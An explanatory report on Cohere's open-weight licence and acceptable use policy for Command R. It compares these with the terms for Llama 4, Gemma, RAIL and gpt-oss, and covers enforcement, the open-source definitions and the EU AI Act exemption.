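Licence terms often change or vanish as models spread, although none of the available studies measures Cohere's models separately. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It compares the licence tags of 320,065 pairs of original and derivative models, and finds that the tags differ in 14.98% of them. Changes from CC BY-NC 4.0 to MIT, which allows commercial use, were more common than the reverse.

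This method would miss many cases in which a derivative's maker dropped Cohere's policy. Cohere's own tag is "cc-by-nc-4.0", so the method counts a derivative with the same tag as unchanged even if its maker deleted every mention of the policy.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues studied applications instead of derivatives in *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025). They selected models with more than 20 likes, searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that load them, and compared the licences. Of the links from non-commercial models, 6.7% led to projects with a non-commercial licence. For models with AI-specific licences, which often restrict particular uses, the figure was 0.4%.

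These numbers probably overstate how often people break the rules. A programmer can put an MIT licence on their own code and leave the model, which users download separately, under its original terms. The results also depend heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues found conflicts in 35.5% of links between models and applications, but in only 3.2% when they applied compatibility rules from an EU licensing tool.

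For their 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked the files of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. This is indirect evidence for Cohere, whose licence isn't permissive, but the same omission would matter more for its terms. Anyone can look up the missing text of Apache 2.0, but if someone shares Command R with only the label "CC BY-NC 4.0", a reader who looks up that licence won't find the policy in it.

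### Finding and stopping misuse

Cohere can suspend a customer who misuses its hosted service, but it can't see or switch off a copy of Command R on someone else's computer. It has to rely on victims, journalists or other users to report misuse. The forms give Cohere a list of people who downloaded the model but don't show what they did with it, and anyone can enter a false name.

If Cohere finds an unauthorised copy online, it can send the host a takedown request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law. Hosts often comply without deciding whether the copyright claim is sound. But if the uploader formally objects, the host can restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless Cohere sues. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests for unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the requests.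 A takedown also doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

Suing could backfire. AI companies often train on text from websites whose terms forbid it, and a company that asks a court to enforce its own online terms may strengthen the case against itself for violating those of others. The company might also lose, and establish that terms like these are unenforceable.

In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. They contrast this with a lawsuit the San Francisco City Attorney brought under California's unfair competition law, over open image models that people had modified to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

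## How the policy compares with other terms for open weights

Cohere's terms restrict making money from a model much more than Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's do, but they list fewer dangerous uses than Meta's and Google's longer policies. Those longer policies now apply mainly to older models. In 2026, Google released its newest open models, Gemma 4, under Apache 2.0, and Meta released one of its two new open models under the same license.

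### Llama and Muse

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) allows free commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Llama 4's release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. A company that passes 700 million later doesn't need one.

Meta, like Cohere, incorporates its acceptable use policy by web address, but the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* is far more detailed than Cohere's. It bans military uses, weapons development, malware, operating critical infrastructure and practising a profession without a licence, and it requires people who build AI systems with Llama 4 to tell their end users about any known dangers. It also denies people and companies based in the European Union a licence for Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. They may still use products that other companies build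 with those models.

Meta still applies these documents to its Llama models. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that Meta edited the published Llama 3 licence in August 2026. Meta changed only web addresses, including the one for the acceptable use policy.

Meta's newer Muse models have different terms. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, came out in August 2026 under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Two months later, Meta released an 816-billion-parameter model under a new Muse Model License. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the license's commercial terms as "limited" but free for many developers. Meta has therefore kept restrictions on its largest open model, while Cohere dropped them from its flagship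 and kept them for translation.

### Gemma

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, cover only the models before Gemma 4. They allow commercial use and incorporate the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which bans malware, tracking people without consent, and automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being. The policy also bans sexually explicit content, except in scientific, educational, documentary and artistic work. Cohere generally allows sexually explicit content.

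Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says the model's Apache 2.0 license offers "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development". The change to Apache 2.0 benefits people who download the weights. When Dawid_M asked on Google's developer forum about using Gemma through the company's servers (*GEMMA API. Important question*), the reply was that a prohibited use policy still applies there. Google has a separate policy for its health models.

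### Responsible AI Licences

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) include use restrictions in the licence text. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022. The BigScience licence allows commercial use but bans, among other things, giving medical advice, publishing generated text without disclosing its origin, and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights.

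BLOOM's licence lists its restrictions in an attachment, so a user can read everything in one document. Anyone who passes on the model must also include those restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the next user. Google's older Gemma terms have almost the same requirement. Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted licences of this kind by the end of 2023.

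### gpt-oss

OpenAI took a much lighter approach in August 2025, when it offered two models under Apache 2.0 and a usage policy (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). The policy, as it appears in OpenAI's *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, is two sentences long. One explains OpenAI's aims, and the other says that users "agree to comply with all applicable law".

Cohere's policy also requires users to obey the law, but OpenAI's doesn't add a list of prohibited uses. OpenAI's policy has little effect on people who were going to obey the law anyway. It's also unclear what OpenAI could do about a breach, because the Apache 2.0 licence doesn't depend on following a separate policy.

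### The terms side by side

The Gemma column covers the models before Gemma 4, and the RAIL column covers the BigScience licence.

| | C4AI licence | Llama 4 | Gemma | RAIL | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | No | Yes, except for the largest companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Names phishing only | Bans malware and disrupting computer systems | Bans phishing and malware | Not named | Not named |
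| Military use | Not named | Banned | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| High-risk decisions | Not named | Bans discrimination in jobs, credit and housing | Bans automated decisions affecting rights or well-being | Bans fully automated decisions that harm legal rights | Not named |
| Training other models on outputs | Bans generating data for this commercially | Allowed, but a model released to others must have "Llama" at the start of its name | Allowed, but the terms cover models trained to perform like Gemma | Allowed, but the terms cover models trained to perform like the original | Allowed |
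| Where the restrictions are | Separate web page | Separate web page | Separate web page | Attachment to the licence | Separate file |
| Can the developer change them later? | No stated right, but it can edit the page | No stated right, but it can edit the page | Yes, Google reserves the right | Not for models already released | No stated right |
| Must users pass them on? | Yes, by including or linking to the licence | Yes, with a copy of the licence | Yes, as an enforceable term | Yes, as an enforceable term | No, only Apache 2.0 |
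| What happens after a breach | Rights end automatically but return if the user cures the breach within 30 days | Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | Google may restrict use or end the licence, and the user must then delete the model | The developer may restrict use | Nothing stated |

### The differences that matter most

The ban on commercial use has the largest effect. It bars arms manufacturers from using Command R, and insurers from automating decisions with it, whether or not Cohere's list of prohibited uses covers those activities. The gaps in the list matter mainly for governments, universities and charities. A government laboratory could design weapons with Command R, but Llama 4's policy forbids using Llama 4 that way. A housing charity that rejects applicants without human review would breach Google's policy but not Cohere's.

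Some gaps in Cohere's policy allow legitimate work. The policy lets a university security team use Command R to write malware for testing its own network, while Meta bans creating malware and makes no exception for testing.

Developers also set very different rules for outputs. Of these five sets of terms, only Cohere's forbids generating training data for profit. Meta used to ban training other models on Llama's outputs but began to allow it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Stanford CRFM suggests that Meta may have done this to gain market share. Google's terms come closest to covering the company that trained a customer-service product on a university's 50,000 question-answer pairs. If the pairs had come from an older Gemma model, and the company had used them to make its own model perform like Gemma, that model would be a derivative under Google's terms. The company could reply that it wanted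 a good customer-service assistant, not a copy of Gemma. It could also argue, as it could against Cohere, that it never agreed to the terms.

Finally, Google and BigScience try harder to bind downstream users. Google counts running a chatbot on an older Gemma model as distributing the model, so the operator must put the use restrictions into its own terms for visitors. Cohere doesn't require someone who only runs a chatbot on Command R to show visitors any terms. If a visitor uses the chatbot to write threats, the Gemma operator has a contract to rely on, but the Command R operator has one only if it wrote its own terms.

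### What a 2024 survey found

Kevin Klyman's 2024 survey for Stanford CRFM covered 30 developers that had use restrictions as of April 2024. Twelve of them published the weights of their main models. He read the policies line by line, listed 127 distinct prohibited uses and recorded which ones each developer named.

Developers that published weights named more prohibited uses on average (24.5) than those that didn't (20). Klyman suggests that many of them reuse RAIL's standard list, and that long lists are little burden to them because they can't enforce most of the prohibitions. He also warns of selection bias, since many other open developers had no policy and were left out. The difference of 4.5 could easily be chance, because there were only 30 policies and they ranged from 6 prohibited uses to 69.

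Klyman classed Cohere as a closed developer with 46 prohibited uses, even though it had released the weights of Command R the month before. This is because he looked first for restrictions in a developer's general terms of service and turned to model licences only if he found none. He therefore counted Cohere's rules for customers. The open-weight policy names only about 20 uses, even if one counts every item in its lists separately.

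The survey also suggests that Cohere was unusual in combining a non-commercial limit with a list of prohibitions. Klyman found that developers of non-commercial research models often used licences without any use restrictions, including ordinary CC BY-NC. Meta did this with its music model MusicGen. He suggests that one reason is that restrictions could deter safety researchers from testing a model.

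### Why the C4AI licence is not open source

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, doesn't approve licences that exclude particular people or fields of activity. Its definition gives business as an example of a field that licences must allow, so the non-commercial limit alone disqualifies the C4AI licence.

Removing that limit wouldn't be enough, because the acceptable use policy also restricts what people may do with the model. Even the ban on fraud is a problem under the definition. The OSI doesn't want software to help fraudsters, but it leaves fraud to the criminal law. Llama 4 has the same problem, and the European Open Source AI Index (2025) notes that the OSI doesn't recognise its licence.

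In October 2024 the OSI published a separate definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release their code and detailed information about the training data, as well as weights that anyone may use for any purpose. A model can therefore have an open-source licence without being open-source AI. Saini (2026), in *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, welcomed Muse Glimmer's "true open source licence" but noted that Meta had released only the weights. The same test applies to Cohere's Apache 2.0 releases.

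### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The EU uses a less strict test. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the models. Stanford CRFM notes that this documentation must include any acceptable use policy. Free and open-source models are exempt from these requirements unless they pose systemic risk, but their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

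In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires users above a certain size to get separate permission. Cohere's non-commercial models therefore don't get the exemption, and neither does Llama 4, whose licence requires separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

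However, the Commission accepts some restrictions that the OSI rejects. A developer may ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the ban is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. If Cohere allowed commercial use and kept only its rules on violence, abuse and fraud, it would have a reasonable case for the exemption. The synthetic data clause would probably still be a problem because it protects Cohere's business, not public safety. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say.

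### The dispute over use restrictions

Danish Contractor and colleagues made the main argument for use restrictions in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). They wrote that ethical guidelines can set norms but are hard to enforce, and that licences could make limits on use legally binding. The legal weaknesses of model licences make this argument less convincing, as does the lack of enforcement. According to Stanford CRFM, Google had disclosed by 2024 that it had taken no action under its general policy on prohibited AI uses.

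Klyman argues that use restrictions can work without lawsuits, because most people don't want to generate prohibited content and companies usually follow licence terms to avoid legal risk. This partly answers Liu and colleagues' complaint that malicious users ignore the rules, since a restriction can still influence a company that is considering a questionable product. But Klyman gives no data on how often this happens.

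Critics reply that caution also has drawbacks. Klyman himself points out that a company's lawyers may advise against using a model with restrictions even if the planned use is harmless. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the model's "clean" Apache licence an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences.

Broad wording can also prohibit useful work. Llama 2's policy banned operating heavy machinery but didn't define the term, so Klyman thinks Meta could plausibly have objected to a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. He adds that a ban on drug-related content could hinder charities that try to make drug use safer. Supporters of such bans can answer that these are drafting problems. Google's exception for educational and artistic work shows that a developer can narrow a ban without dropping it.

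Use restrictions add up when people combine programs or models, and better drafting by each developer wouldn't solve that problem. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, argued in 2012 that if programmers each added their own conditions on use, people running a system made of many programs would have to obey all of them. Klyman sees a similar difficulty when developers merge models with different policies. Shared terms such as RAIL reduce this difficulty, but he warns that developers who copy a standard list are less likely to think about each item.

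Researchers also disagree about who should make the rules. Contractor and colleagues want developers to be able to control how people use their work. Klyman objects that companies write acceptable use policies without input from users, and largely to reduce their own legal and reputational risks. He notes that releasing weights without restrictions lets the companies that build on a model choose their own rules. A supporter of restrictions could respond that some of those companies would not set any rules.

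The argument that restrictions influence cautious companies is weaker for Cohere than for Meta or Google. Cohere's non-commercial licence already turns most companies away, and those that buy a commercial licence negotiate their own terms.
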